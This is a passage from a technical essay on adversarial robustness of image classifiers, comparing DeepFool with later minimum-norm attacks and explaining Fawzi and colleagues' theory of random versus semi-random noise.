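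The fast gradient sign method's perturbations were between 3.5 times (fully connected network) and 25 times (GoogLeNet) as large as DeepFool's, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The method has no rule for choosing $\epsilon$, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the smallest value at which a network misclassified 90% of the perturbed images. Every image therefore received a perturbation large enough for nearly the hardest of them, whereas DeepFool fitted the length to each one. The ℓ2 norm also puts the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage because it changes every pixel by the full $\epsilon$. In the ℓ∞ norm, for which the method was designed, the gap shrinks to roughly two- to threefold: 0.26 against 0.10 for LeNet on MNIST, 0.11 against 0.04 for the fully connected network, 0.024 against 0.008 for Network in Network and 0.028 against 0.015 for LeNet on CIFAR-10. These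 values are again relative to the norm of the image, and the 90% rule still inflates those for the fast gradient sign method.

### Training on perturbed pictures

Could short perturbations also make a network more robust? Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues perturbed the training pictures of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and continued training on these pictures alone for five epochs, or passes through the set. It was an early and simple form of adversarial training, with perturbations that stayed fixed while the network changed. With pictures from DeepFool, relative robustness rose by 50% on the MNIST networks and by about 40% on Network in Network. With pictures from the fast gradient sign method, it sometimes fell. The test errors moved apart as well:

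| Network | Extra training on clean pictures | On DeepFool pictures | On fast gradient sign pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The EPFL researchers suspected that the fast gradient sign perturbations were large enough to change what a picture showed, so the network was learning from wrongly labelled pictures. To test this, they repeated the training with DeepFool's perturbations multiplied by 2 and by 3, and the resulting networks were less robust than those trained with the original perturbations. In one illustration, the magnified perturbation turns a handwritten 1 into something close to a 7. The experiment supports their explanation, but the gains in robustness are less certain. They measured those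 gains with DeepFool on networks trained against DeepFool, and a network can become harder for one algorithm to fool without its boundary moving equally far away.

They also trained Network in Network further on fast gradient sign examples, at a tenth of the original learning rate, and measured its robustness after each epoch with both the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. The training appeared to help much more when measured with the fast gradient sign method than with DeepFool. Only DeepFool showed that robustness dropped after the first extra epoch. Measuring robustness with an inaccurate attack can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a defence works.

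### Shorter perturbations than DeepFool's

The warning soon applied to DeepFool too. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the weighted sum of 2013, but replaced its loss term with one based on the difference between class scores. Their attack aims at a chosen wrong class, so for a fair comparison with DeepFool, which accepts any wrong class, they tried all the wrong classes and kept the easiest. On their MNIST network the average ℓ2 norm was 1.36, against 2.11 for DeepFool. On their CIFAR-10 network it was 0.17 against 0.85. Both attacks succeeded on every image. (These distances and all those below are plain ℓ2 norms, not divided by the norm of the image, on a scale where the step from black to white is 1.)

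The fivefold gap on CIFAR-10 is probably not typical. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) found a median distance of 0.15 for DeepFool and 0.10 for their own improved attack, using a network design from the earlier attack studies trained on CIFAR-10. The smaller gap may be partly due to the use of medians, which, unlike means, are barely affected by a few images on which an algorithm does very badly. Even so, both comparisons show that DeepFool overstated the distance to the boundary.

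Carlini and Wagner's attack was accurate but slow, with tens of thousands of gradient computations per image in its usual setting. Three later attacks aimed for similar accuracy at a lower price:

- DDN, which Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, fixes the length of the perturbation at each step and uses the gradient only to choose its direction. If the current image fools the network, the next perturbation is slightly shorter, and otherwise slightly longer. The method won the untargeted attack track of the NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge.
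- FAB, by Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, is the closest relative of DeepFool. It also approximates the boundary with a hyperplane, but it keeps drawing the point back towards the original image. It covers the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.
- FMN, by Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, looks for the most confident misclassification within a size limit and adjusts the limit as it goes. It extends to the number of changed pixel values, the ℓ0 norm, and in the ℓ2 norm it performed about as well as the best attacks of the time.

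Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran all of these on the same networks, together with ALMA, a 2021 attack based on Lagrange multipliers. The table below gives the median distance each attack found, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets. The first network is a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and the other two are 50-layer ResNets for ImageNet, one with ordinary and one with adversarial training.

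| Attack | Wide ResNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, adversarially trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
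| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

DeepFool's distances are about three times the smallest ones found on the two ordinary networks and 1.7 times on the adversarially trained one. DeepFool's median distance for the ordinary ResNet-50, divided by the norm of an average ImageNet picture (196 on this scale), gives a relative robustness of about 0.0016, close to the value it gave for GoogLeNet in 2015. The best attacks give about 0.0005. If DeepFool overestimated the distances by a similar factor on the networks of 2015, they were even more fragile than it indicated.

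Results on the newer transformer architecture were practically the same as on the Wide ResNet. On a vision transformer with 98.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the median perturbation size was 0.29 for DeepFool and 0.10 for SuperDeepFool.

The error was larger on a network trained on MNIST to give provable guarantees. DeepFool's median was 5.31, compared with 1.26 for ALMA and 1.37 for SuperDeepFool. DeepFool also failed on 6.6% of the images, but Carlini and Wagner's attack, for years the reference for accuracy, succeeded on only 4.63%.

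### Too long and in the wrong direction

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues checked whether DeepFool's perturbations end on the boundary and meet it at a right angle, as minimal perturbations do.

For the first, they gradually shortened the perturbations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to see when an 18-layer ResNet returned to its original labels. The fooling rate dropped sharply only at about 90% of the original length, whereas perturbations ending exactly on the boundary would have failed at the slightest shortening. Many of them therefore overshot by roughly a tenth. The deliberate factor of 1.02 explains only a small part of this, and the rest is the kind of error seen in the example with the circle.

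For the second, they computed the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the gradient at its end, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. DeepFool's average was 0.89 on LeNet, a simple network from DeepFool's time, but 0.14 on the 18-layer ResNet and 0.21 on the Wide ResNet. On these deeper networks, its perturbations ran almost along the boundary. If the boundary were flat, a cosine of 0.21 would make the shortest perturbation a fifth as long as DeepFool's. The best attacks found perturbations about a third as long as DeepFool's, so either the boundary bends noticeably over such distances or these attacks also fail to find the shortest perturbation.

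DeepFool's perturbation can point in the wrong direction even when the boundary is flat. Let $f(x) = (1 - x_1)(1 + x_2^2)$, whose boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 1$, and start at $(0, 1)$. The shortest perturbation is $(1, 0)$. But $f$ also depends on $x_2$, and its gradient at the start is $(-2, 2)$, so DeepFool first moves diagonally to $(0.5, 0.5)$. After two more steps it reaches about $(1, 0.32)$. The total perturbation, $(1, -0.68)$, has length 1.21 instead of 1.

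SuperDeepFool corrects this with one additional operation. Once DeepFool has crossed the boundary at a point $\tilde{x}$, the algorithm computes the gradient difference $w$ between the new class and the original one at that point. It then keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along $w$:

$$x \leftarrow x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0)^\top w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w .$$

In the example, the gradient at the end point is horizontal, so the projection removes the vertical part of the perturbation and leaves $(1, 0)$, the correct answer. In a real network, the projected point usually falls back inside the original region, and the algorithm reruns DeepFool from there. Five or six rounds are normally enough. The projection does not help with the circle, where the direction was already right. For such cases, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues add a line search, which shortens the final perturbation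 until it ends on the boundary.

The line search separates the two errors. On the Wide ResNet, it reduced DeepFool's median from 0.19 to 0.16, but SuperDeepFool's was 0.09, so most of the excess came from the error in direction. (The 0.19 comes from a separate comparison in the same paper and differs from the 0.26 in the table above, so the exact size of the excess is uncertain.) On one adversarially trained network, the line search removed most of the excess, reducing DeepFool's median from 1.36 to 1.13, compared with 1.04 for SuperDeepFool.

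They also tried projecting more often. Alternating single DeepFool steps with single projections gave a median of 0.13 on the small CIFAR-10 network, and three projections after every step gave 0.14, both worse than the 0.10 from letting DeepFool reach the boundary first. They speculated that each projection shortens the perturbation and can undo progress towards the boundary. They proved that DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary if it is close enough and the gradient neither vanishes nor changes too quickly, and that repeated projections lead either to a right angle or to a perturbation of length zero. They had no proof for the two combined.

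DeepFool's errors can also distort comparisons between networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet with and without max-pooling, a layer that passes on only the largest value in each small patch. With pooling, DeepFool's estimate of the median distance to the boundary more than doubled, from 0.40 to 0.90. SuperDeepFool's estimate rose only from 0.16 to 0.21, and ALMA's from 0.19 to 0.23. Pooling does seem to help, but most of the apparent gain came from DeepFool doing worse on the network with pooling. In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had warned that the fast gradient sign method could lead to this kind of mistake.

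### Distances and budgets

DeepFool and its successors are minimum-norm attacks, which look for the shortest perturbation that changes each image's label. Fixed-budget attacks instead limit the size of the perturbation, for example to an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, and count how many images the network still classifies correctly when the attacker may do anything within that limit. The fast gradient sign method and its iterated form, projected gradient descent, are fixed-budget attacks.

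A fixed budget suits security questions where the attacker has a natural limit. But it gives only one number per network, which can be useless if the limit is badly chosen. In the pooling experiment, both versions of the ResNet had 0% accuracy under projected gradient descent at the usual 8/255, so a test at that limit would have shown no difference between them. At 2/255, a strong combination of attacks called AutoAttack left 1.1% of the images correctly classified without pooling and 17.2% with it. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for every image, and the result for any limit can be calculated from these distances. For example, the median distance is the limit at which half the attacks succeed.

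DeepFool's distances are upper bounds on the true distances to the boundary. A successful perturbation proves that the boundary is at most that far away, but when DeepFool fails or finds an overlong perturbation, a better attack might still find a shorter one. Its results can therefore show that a network is fragile, but they are poor evidence that it is robust.

### DeepFool in a large comparison

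Nearly every new attack beats its predecessors in the paper that introduces it, where its inventors choose the networks and settings. In *AttackBench* (2024), Cinà, Rony and colleagues tried to compare attacks under the same conditions. They ran 102 implementations of about twenty attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. They limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

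For every image, they recorded the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks had found, and treated these as the results of an ideal attack. An attack's score depends on how closely its curve of accuracy against perturbation size follows that of the ideal attack. A score of 100% means the attack always found the smallest known perturbation, and 0% means it found none within the range considered.

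DDN came first in the ℓ2 norm on both datasets, with 92.9% on CIFAR-10. DeepFool was among the five worst entries on CIFAR-10 in both norms tested, with 40.6% in the ℓ2 norm and 46.8% in the ℓ∞ norm for the Foolbox library's implementation. The benchmark is not fully independent of the attacks it ranks, because team members Rony and Pintor are the first authors of the DDN and FMN papers respectively. However, DeepFool's low position agrees with what its co-inventor found in *SuperDeepFool*.

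DeepFool's average conceals large differences between the networks:

| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool (ℓ2) | DDN (ℓ2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 67.2% | 98.0% |
| Provable guarantees | 57.6% | 88.7% |
| Adversarial training with calibrated confidence | 27.1% | 97.9% |
| Misleading gradients | 0.9% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial training with extra generated data | 50.0% | 96.6% |

The fourth network uses a defence that makes gradients unreliable, so methods that rely on a linear approximation fail there. FAB, another such method, also scored about 1% on this network, although it scored above 93% on three of the other four. Without this network, DeepFool's average would be about 50%.

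The benchmark's score does not account for computation, and DeepFool uses little. On the undefended network, the original implementation made 4 forward and 24 backward passes, while DDN made about 1,000 of each. But other fast methods did better, so DeepFool no longer offers the best accuracy for the computation it uses on an undefended network. A trust-region attack from 2018, which keeps each step within a radius where the approximation should hold, scored 87.6% on the same network with 54 forward and 27 backward passes. It was less dependable on other networks, and fooled only 38.6% of the images on the last one in the table.

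Cinà and colleagues also found that DeepFool's results depend on the implementation. On the undefended network, the original code and the Foolbox version both scored 67.2%. The version in the ART library scored 47.9%, changed the label of only 78.1% of the images and used up the whole budget. The TorchAttacks version could crash while processing a batch of images. A published DeepFool distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which implementation produced it.

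AttackBench did not cover SuperDeepFool, so the evidence for its lead over the other attacks comes from its inventors' own measurements. They also tested it as a replacement for the slowest part of AutoAttack, which many researchers use to evaluate defences. The modified version was up to three times as fast. On four of six adversarially trained networks, it reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 4.2 percentage points more than the original AutoAttack did. On one it was weaker, leaving 68.4% of the images correctly classified, compared with 67.6% for the original.

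Researchers still use DeepFool, but seldom as the definitive measure of a network's robustness. It serves as a baseline for new attacks and is available in the common software libraries. It is also used as a component of larger algorithms, where finding a way across the boundary quickly matters more than finding the shortest one. SuperDeepFool calls it in every round, and the EPFL group had already used it as a component in 2016 to build universal perturbations.

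## 2016: random noise against worst-case noise

DeepFool's measurements showed that the decision boundaries of deep networks lie very close to ordinary photographs, yet random noise as long as the distance to the boundary almost never crosses it. In August 2016, in *Robustness of classifiers: from adversarial to random noise*, Fawzi and colleagues proved that when the boundary is flat or nearly flat, random noise has to be longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of dimensions. They also covered intermediate cases where an attacker may pick the worst perturbation, but only from a randomly drawn part of the input space.

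### Random and semi-random noise

Let $x$ be an image with $d$ pixel values. A subspace $S$ of dimension $m$ consists of all weighted sums of $m$ independent directions, as a flat sheet through the centre of a room consists of all weighted sums of two. Fawzi and colleagues drew the $m$ directions at random, each uniformly from all directions in the input space. They then looked for the shortest perturbation within $S$ that changes the label:

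$$r_S^* = \arg\min_{r \in S} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x + r) \neq \hat{k}(x) .$$

If $m = d$, the subspace is the whole input space and $r_S^*$ is the minimal adversarial perturbation, written $r^*$ here. If $m = 1$, the perturbation is random noise, because the subspace is a single line in a random direction and the attacker can only choose how far to move along it and which way. For values of $m$ in between, Fawzi and colleagues introduced the term semi-random noise, meaning the worst perturbation the attacker can pick within a randomly chosen subspace.

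### The ratio for a flat boundary

Take a linear classifier with two classes and the score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$. If a perturbation has to lie in $S$, only the part of $w$ that lies in $S$, its projection $P_S w$, affects how the score changes. The best perturbation runs along this projection and has length $|f(x)|/\|P_S w\|_2$, whereas an unrestricted attacker needs only $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$. The ratio of the two lengths is

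$$\frac{\|r_S^*\|_2}{\|r^*\|_2} = \frac{\|w\|_2}{\|P_S w\|_2} .$$

The remaining step is to find the typical length of $P_S w$. Projecting a fixed vector of length 1 onto a random subspace has the same statistics as projecting a random vector of length 1 onto its first $m$ coordinates. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and since no coordinate is special, each square averages $1/d$. The first $m$ together average $m/d$. A random subspace thus captures about $m/d$ of the normal vector's squared length, or $\sqrt{m/d}$ of its length, and

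$$\|r_S^*\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\, \|r^*\|_2 .$$

An ImageNet picture has 150,528 dimensions, so random noise has to be about 388 times as long as the minimal perturbation to fool the classifier. In a random subspace of ten dimensions the factor falls to 123, and in one with 1% of the dimensions (1,505) it is only 10. For CaffeNet, DeepFool estimated the minimal perturbation at 0.0027 of the image's norm. By this formula, random noise would have to be about as long as the image itself, but an attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions would need less than 3% of the image's norm.

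The cancellation argument of Goodfellow and colleagues gave the same factor of 388, but only for weights of equal size. The projection argument works for any weights and extends the laboratory's 2015 $\sqrt{d}$ result to subspaces.

A particular subspace can capture more or less of the normal vector than the average one. For a linear classifier with $L$ classes, the first theorem of Fawzi and colleagues bounds this variation:

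$$\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\,\|r^*\|_2 \;\le\; \|r_S^*\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\,\|r^*\|_2$$

with a probability of at least $1 - 2(L+1)\delta$, where

$$\zeta_1 = \left(1 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}} + \tfrac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \zeta_2 = \left(\max\left(\tfrac{1}{e}\delta^{2/m},\; 1 - \sqrt{2(1-\delta^{2/m})}\right)\right)^{-1}.$$

Both constants approach 1 as $m$ grows, and neither depends on $d$. Fawzi and colleagues plotted them for $\delta = 0.05$, where they lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once $m$ reaches 250. But this $\delta$ is too large for the tasks in the paper. With ten classes, the guaranteed probability would be $1 - 1.1$, which is negative. For 1,000 classes and 95% confidence, $\delta$ has to be about 0.000025. The result is still tight in a large subspace. When the subspace has 1% of ImageNet's dimensions, the factor lies between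 9.2 and 11.

For a single random direction, the same $\delta$ gives a factor between 72 and 26 million. The range is this wide largely because one small $\delta$ is applied to all classes. Proving the upper limit requires only the nearest rival class, and if each limit is allowed a 2.5% chance of failing, the same proof gives a factor between 72 and about 26,000. Some of the remaining width is unavoidable, because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away. With a single rival class, the median factor would be 575 and the mean would be infinite.

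### How much the boundary may bend

A perturbation from a small random subspace travels mostly sideways. To reach a flat boundary at a distance $r$, it moves $r$ towards the boundary and about $r\sqrt{d/m}$ parallel to it. If the boundary curves away like a sphere of radius $R$, then over that sideways distance it drops behind its tangent plane by roughly

$$\frac{(r\sqrt{d/m})^2}{2R} = \frac{r^2 d}{2mR} .$$

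The flat prediction can hold only if this gap is small compared with $r$, so $R$ must be much larger than $rd/2m$. When $m$ is 1% of $d$, $rd/2m$ is 50 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction in an ImageNet picture, it is 75,000 times that distance.

To turn this into a theorem, Fawzi and colleagues defined a measure of curvature using balls. For each point $p$ on the boundary between two classes $i$ and $j$, they considered the largest ball that lies entirely in the region of class $i$ and touches the boundary at $p$, did the same for class $j$, and kept the smaller of the two radii. The smallest such radius over all points of the boundary is $q$, and the curvature is $\kappa = 1/q$. A flat boundary has a curvature of 0 because balls of any size fit on both sides, while a sphere of radius $R$ has a curvature of $1/R$.

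This measure also depends on how far apart different parts of the boundary are. If the boundary is two parallel flat sheets two units apart, the largest ball that fits between them has radius 1, so $\kappa = 1$ even though neither sheet bends. This dependence is useful because a perturbation that travels far sideways could reach a distant part of the boundary. The definition considers only two classes at a time because the full decision boundary has sharp corners where three regions meet, even for a linear classifier.

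Let $r^k$ be the shortest perturbation that takes the image across the boundary with class $k$, and $r_S^k$ the shortest one within $S$. The second theorem requires that

$$\kappa\, \|r^k\|_2 \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\,\frac{m}{d} ,$$

and it then guarantees, with a probability of at least $1 - 4\delta$, that

$$\left(1 - 0.625\,\|r^k\|_2\,\kappa\,\zeta_2\frac{d}{m}\right)\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} \;\le\; \frac{\|r_S^k\|_2}{\|r^k\|_2} \;\le\; \left(1 + 2.25\,\|r^k\|_2\,\kappa\,\zeta_2\frac{d}{m}\right)\sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} .$$

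When $\kappa = 0$, the brackets equal 1 and the result reduces to the linear one. If $\zeta_2$ is 1, for example, the condition limits the gap behind the tangent plane to about a tenth of the distance to the boundary.

To prove the upper limit, Fawzi and colleagues placed a ball of radius $1/\kappa$ inside the region of class $k$, touching the boundary at the point nearest to the image. Any perturbation that enters the ball has crossed the boundary, so the boundary is no farther away than the ball's surface. They then cut the ball with the plane that contains both $r^k$ and the best perturbation in $S$ for the tangent plane. This reduces the problem to basic trigonometry with a point, a circle and the circle's tangent line. For the lower limit, they put the ball on the image's side of the boundary.

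The condition could not be relaxed much for the worst shapes. Suppose the region of class $k$ is a ball and the image lies outside it. A line from the image misses the ball if it points too far away from the ball's centre, and for a typical random subspace this happens once $\kappa\|r^k\|_2$ exceeds about $0.5\,m/d$. The theorem's limit is $0.2\,m/d$, so a proof that covers every shape could relax the condition by a factor of at most about 2.5.

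With many classes, some have boundaries so far from the image that they cannot satisfy the condition. They also cannot matter, since the attacker reaches a nearer class first. A corollary therefore leaves out every class whose boundary is more than $1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{d/m}$ times as far away as the nearest one. If the condition holds for all the others, then

$$0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\,\|r^*\|_2 \;\le\; \|r_S^*\|_2 \;\le\; 1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\,\|r^*\|_2$$

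with a probability of at least $1 - 4(L+2)\delta$. The numbers 0.875 and 1.45 are what the brackets become when the curvature is as large as the condition permits.

For 1,000 classes, 95% confidence and 1% of ImageNet's dimensions, the corollary puts the factor between 8 and 16. It requires the balls at the boundary with the nearest class to have a radius at least 600 times the distance to that boundary, and the required radius grows in proportion to the distance for classes farther away. For a single random direction, the required radius is about $10^{16}$ times the distance. By DeepFool's estimate for CaffeNet, an all-black and an all-white picture are only about 730 minimal perturbations apart, so for purely random noise the corollary covers practically only flat boundaries.

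### Measured ratios

Fawzi and colleagues tested the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule on four networks, including VGG-F, a small and fast ImageNet network. For each of 1,000 pictures per network, they drew a new random subspace, estimated $r_S^*$ and $r^*$ with a method similar to DeepFool, and divided the ratio of their lengths by $\sqrt{d/m}$. A value of 1 means the rule is exact. The table gives the mean and standard deviation.

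| Share of dimensions, $m/d$ | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| 1/16 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.02 ± 0.03 |
| 1/36 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.02 ± 0.05 |
| 1/64 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 |
| 1/100 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

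The largest mean error is 10%, which is small for a rule derived from linear classifiers. The last row can also be compared with the values expected from a linear classifier with one rival class. On MNIST, 1/100 of the dimensions is about eight, and the linear value is roughly 1.1 ± 0.3, so LeNet's boundaries show no sign of bending. The linear value is 1.03 ± 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 ± 0.02 on ImageNet. The measured means on these two datasets are 4% to 7% higher, and the spread is larger. Boundaries that curve gently away from the images would have this effect, but so would a search that works slightly worse inside a subspace.

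These are ratios of two estimates. Later attacks found much shorter perturbations than DeepFool did on deeper networks, and if DeepFool's error is larger in the full space than in a subspace, the true ratios are higher than those in the table.

The table also stops at 1/100, which on ImageNet still leaves about 1,500 dimensions. For purely random noise, where the factor reaches 388, the paper gives only an example, in which each of three perturbations makes VGG-F label a photograph of a cauliflower "artichoke". The random noise is plainly visible, the semi-random perturbation from ten dimensions is much fainter, and the minimal perturbation is fainter still.

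In another demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" (the conference, its host country and the year), written at random positions and sizes. It had about one dimension for every 228 in the image. The shortest perturbation in this subspace that changed the label, from "potflower" to "pineapple", was a jumble of the words too faint to see in the image. The $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule predicts a factor of 15 here, although the theorem does not strictly apply because the subspace is not uniformly random. The example still illustrates that an attacker can impose considerable structure on a perturbation and keep it invisible.

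*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) tested the 2016 rule independently. The team studied subspaces because an attacker may control only some of a system's sensors. They used projected gradient descent instead of DeepFool on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a 9-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet, and recorded the share of images misclassified at each perturbation size $\epsilon$. Each subspace dimension gave a different curve of attack success against $\epsilon$, but with the ℓ2 norm the curves nearly coincided when plotted against $\epsilon\sqrt{m/d}$. This is the 2016 rule in another form, now observed on newer networks.

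With the ℓ∞ norm, Godfrey and colleagues found that success depends on $\epsilon\, m/d$, without the square root. A linear classifier explains the difference. If an attacker may change $m$ randomly chosen pixel values by up to $\epsilon$ each, the score changes by up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights at those pixels, which is on average $m/d$ of the total. An attacker with access to 1% of the pixel values therefore needs changes 100 times as large as with access to all of them, compared with 10 times in the ℓ2 norm. The claim that semi-random noise is nearly as dangerous as worst-case noise thus depends on measuring perturbations by their Euclidean length. Godfrey and colleagues saw the match with the linear formula as evidence that adversarial examples arise because networks are locally close to linear.

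### Flatness judged from pictures

Because the rule fitted so well, Fawzi and colleagues inferred that the boundaries of these networks have little curvature. The theorem shows that low curvature is enough for the rule to hold, but not that the rule requires it, so they looked for direct evidence. They drew two-dimensional slices of the boundary rather than compute $\kappa$, which would mean finding the most sharply curved point on a surface with up to 150,527 dimensions.

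Each slice contains the image, the minimal perturbation $r^*$ and one random direction. In the VGG-F slice, the boundary is nearly straight over a width of 250 times the distance from the image to the boundary, apart from corners where another class takes over. The vertical axis covers only five such distances, so the drawing exaggerates any bending. LeNet's boundary on CIFAR-10 also looks nearly flat over a width of 350 distances. The boundary looks more curved in the MNIST slice because that slice is only 12.5 distances wide. From the curves in the VGG-F slice, Fawzi and colleagues estimated a curvature small enough to satisfy the corollary's condition for $m = 0.001d$, or about 150 dimensions. They acknowledged that this estimate is not the $\kappa$ of the theorem.

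A slice along a random direction is a poor way to find sharp bends, because the curvature it shows is a weighted average of the curvatures along all directions of the boundary, each with a weight of only about $1/d$. If an ImageNet network's boundary were strongly curved in 100 directions and flat in all others, a typical random slice would show about 1/1,500 of the strong curvature and look almost straight. When the laboratory measured principal curvatures directly in 2017, it found a similar pattern, with many nearly flat directions and a few strongly curved ones. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review from the same laboratory by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, shows four slices of one network's boundary near an image. Two are strongly curved and one is flat. The fourth uses two random directions and leaves out the minimal perturbation, and in it the boundary is very far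 from the image.

One of the paper's conference reviewers asked how anyone could know the curvature of a general classifier's boundary. Another objected that Fawzi and colleagues simply assume the curvature to be well defined and small, and called the contribution somewhat incremental. The concern that the curvature may not be well defined applies to most modern networks. VGG-19, for instance, consists of piecewise linear units, so its boundary is made of flat pieces that meet at ridges. No ball fits into the narrow side of a ridge, however shallow the ridge is, so the curvature there is infinite by the paper's definition.

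Taken literally, the curvature condition fails for networks on which the rule holds to within a few percent. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the condition has to cover the worst bend anywhere on the boundary, while a random perturbation passes over the boundary in a typical direction, where the average bending matters. The slices are reasonable evidence about that average. They support the explanation that random noise fails because it moves the image almost parallel to a boundary that is flat in most directions, but not the stronger claim that the boundary has little curvature everywhere.

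### Other types of noise

The theorem required a strict condition, and measurements for purely random noise were missing. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) addressed both gaps in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They also defined robustness slightly differently. In the 2016 paper, it was the distance along one randomly drawn direction at which the label changes. In the 2018 paper, it was how strong the noise must be for at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the noisy copies of an image to receive a new label. This is closer to what a user with a noisy camera would want to know, and it avoids the problem of the rare lines that almost never meet the boundary.

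Franceschi and colleagues replaced the assumption of low curvature with a requirement that the boundary be locally approximately flat. Within a radius $\eta$ of the image, at least as large as the noise in question, the boundary must stay between two planes parallel to its tangent plane at the point nearest the image. These planes lie on either side of the tangent plane, each at a distance from it of $\gamma$ times the image's distance to the boundary. This condition permits ridges and doesn't restrict the boundary far from real images. The conclusions hold even if the condition is met only with high probability, so the boundary can curve strongly in a few directions as long as random noise rarely follows them. The limits for linear classifiers widen only modestly, by factors of $1 - \gamma$ and $1 + \gamma$.

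The first family of noise consists of vectors drawn uniformly from all those whose ℓp norm is at most 1, and then scaled up. The ℓp norm is $(\sum_i |r_i|^p)^{1/p}$. With $p = 1$, the noise is concentrated on few pixels, like grains of salt and pepper on the picture. With $p = \infty$, every pixel value changes by an independent random amount. If both the noise and the minimal perturbation are measured in the ℓp norm, the ratio between them is, up to constants that depend only on $\varepsilon$,

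$$d^{1/p}\, \frac{\|w\|_{p'}}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{p'} = 1 ,$$

where $w$ is the normal vector at the nearest boundary point. For $p = 2$ the fraction equals 1 and the familiar $\sqrt{d}$ remains. For other norms, the ratio depends on how the classifier spreads its weight over the pixels. If it uses a single pixel value and $p = \infty$, the ratio is 1, and random noise is about as harmful as the worst case. If the normal vector points in a random direction, the ratio is again of order $\sqrt{d}$ for every $p$ above 1, and slightly larger, about $\sqrt{2d\ln d}$, for $p = 1$.

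Franceschi and colleagues condensed this into a formula with one free constant. They set the constant to 0.72 using a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and applied it unchanged to VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet pictures. For $\varepsilon = 1.5\%$, the predictions were close to the measured noise levels for every $p$ they tried. In the ℓ2 norm, the formula gives a ratio of about $0.5\sqrt{d}$, so 1.5% of noisy copies change their label when the noise is about 200 times as long as the minimal perturbation. This test used random noise in the full input space, which the 2016 table had not covered. The distances were again computed with DeepFool, so any error in its estimates would affect these results too.

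They also used the formula to predict how coarsely one can store a picture before its label changes. Rounding brightness values to a grid with steps of size $\Delta$ adds an error of at most $\Delta/2$ to each value, which behaves much like random noise with $p = \infty$. The largest tolerable step is then

$$\Delta = \frac{2 \cdot 0.72}{\sqrt{\pi}}\sqrt{d}\;\|r_\infty^*\|_\infty ,$$

where $r_\infty^*$ is the minimal perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose changing every value by a tenth of a brightness step, in the right direction, is enough to fool the network. The formula gives a tolerable rounding step of about 32, which leaves eight brightness levels, or three bits per value instead of eight. On 8,000 ImageNet pictures the prediction was a good approximation for VGG-19, and most of the pictures did keep their labels at around three bits, despite obvious damage to their appearance.

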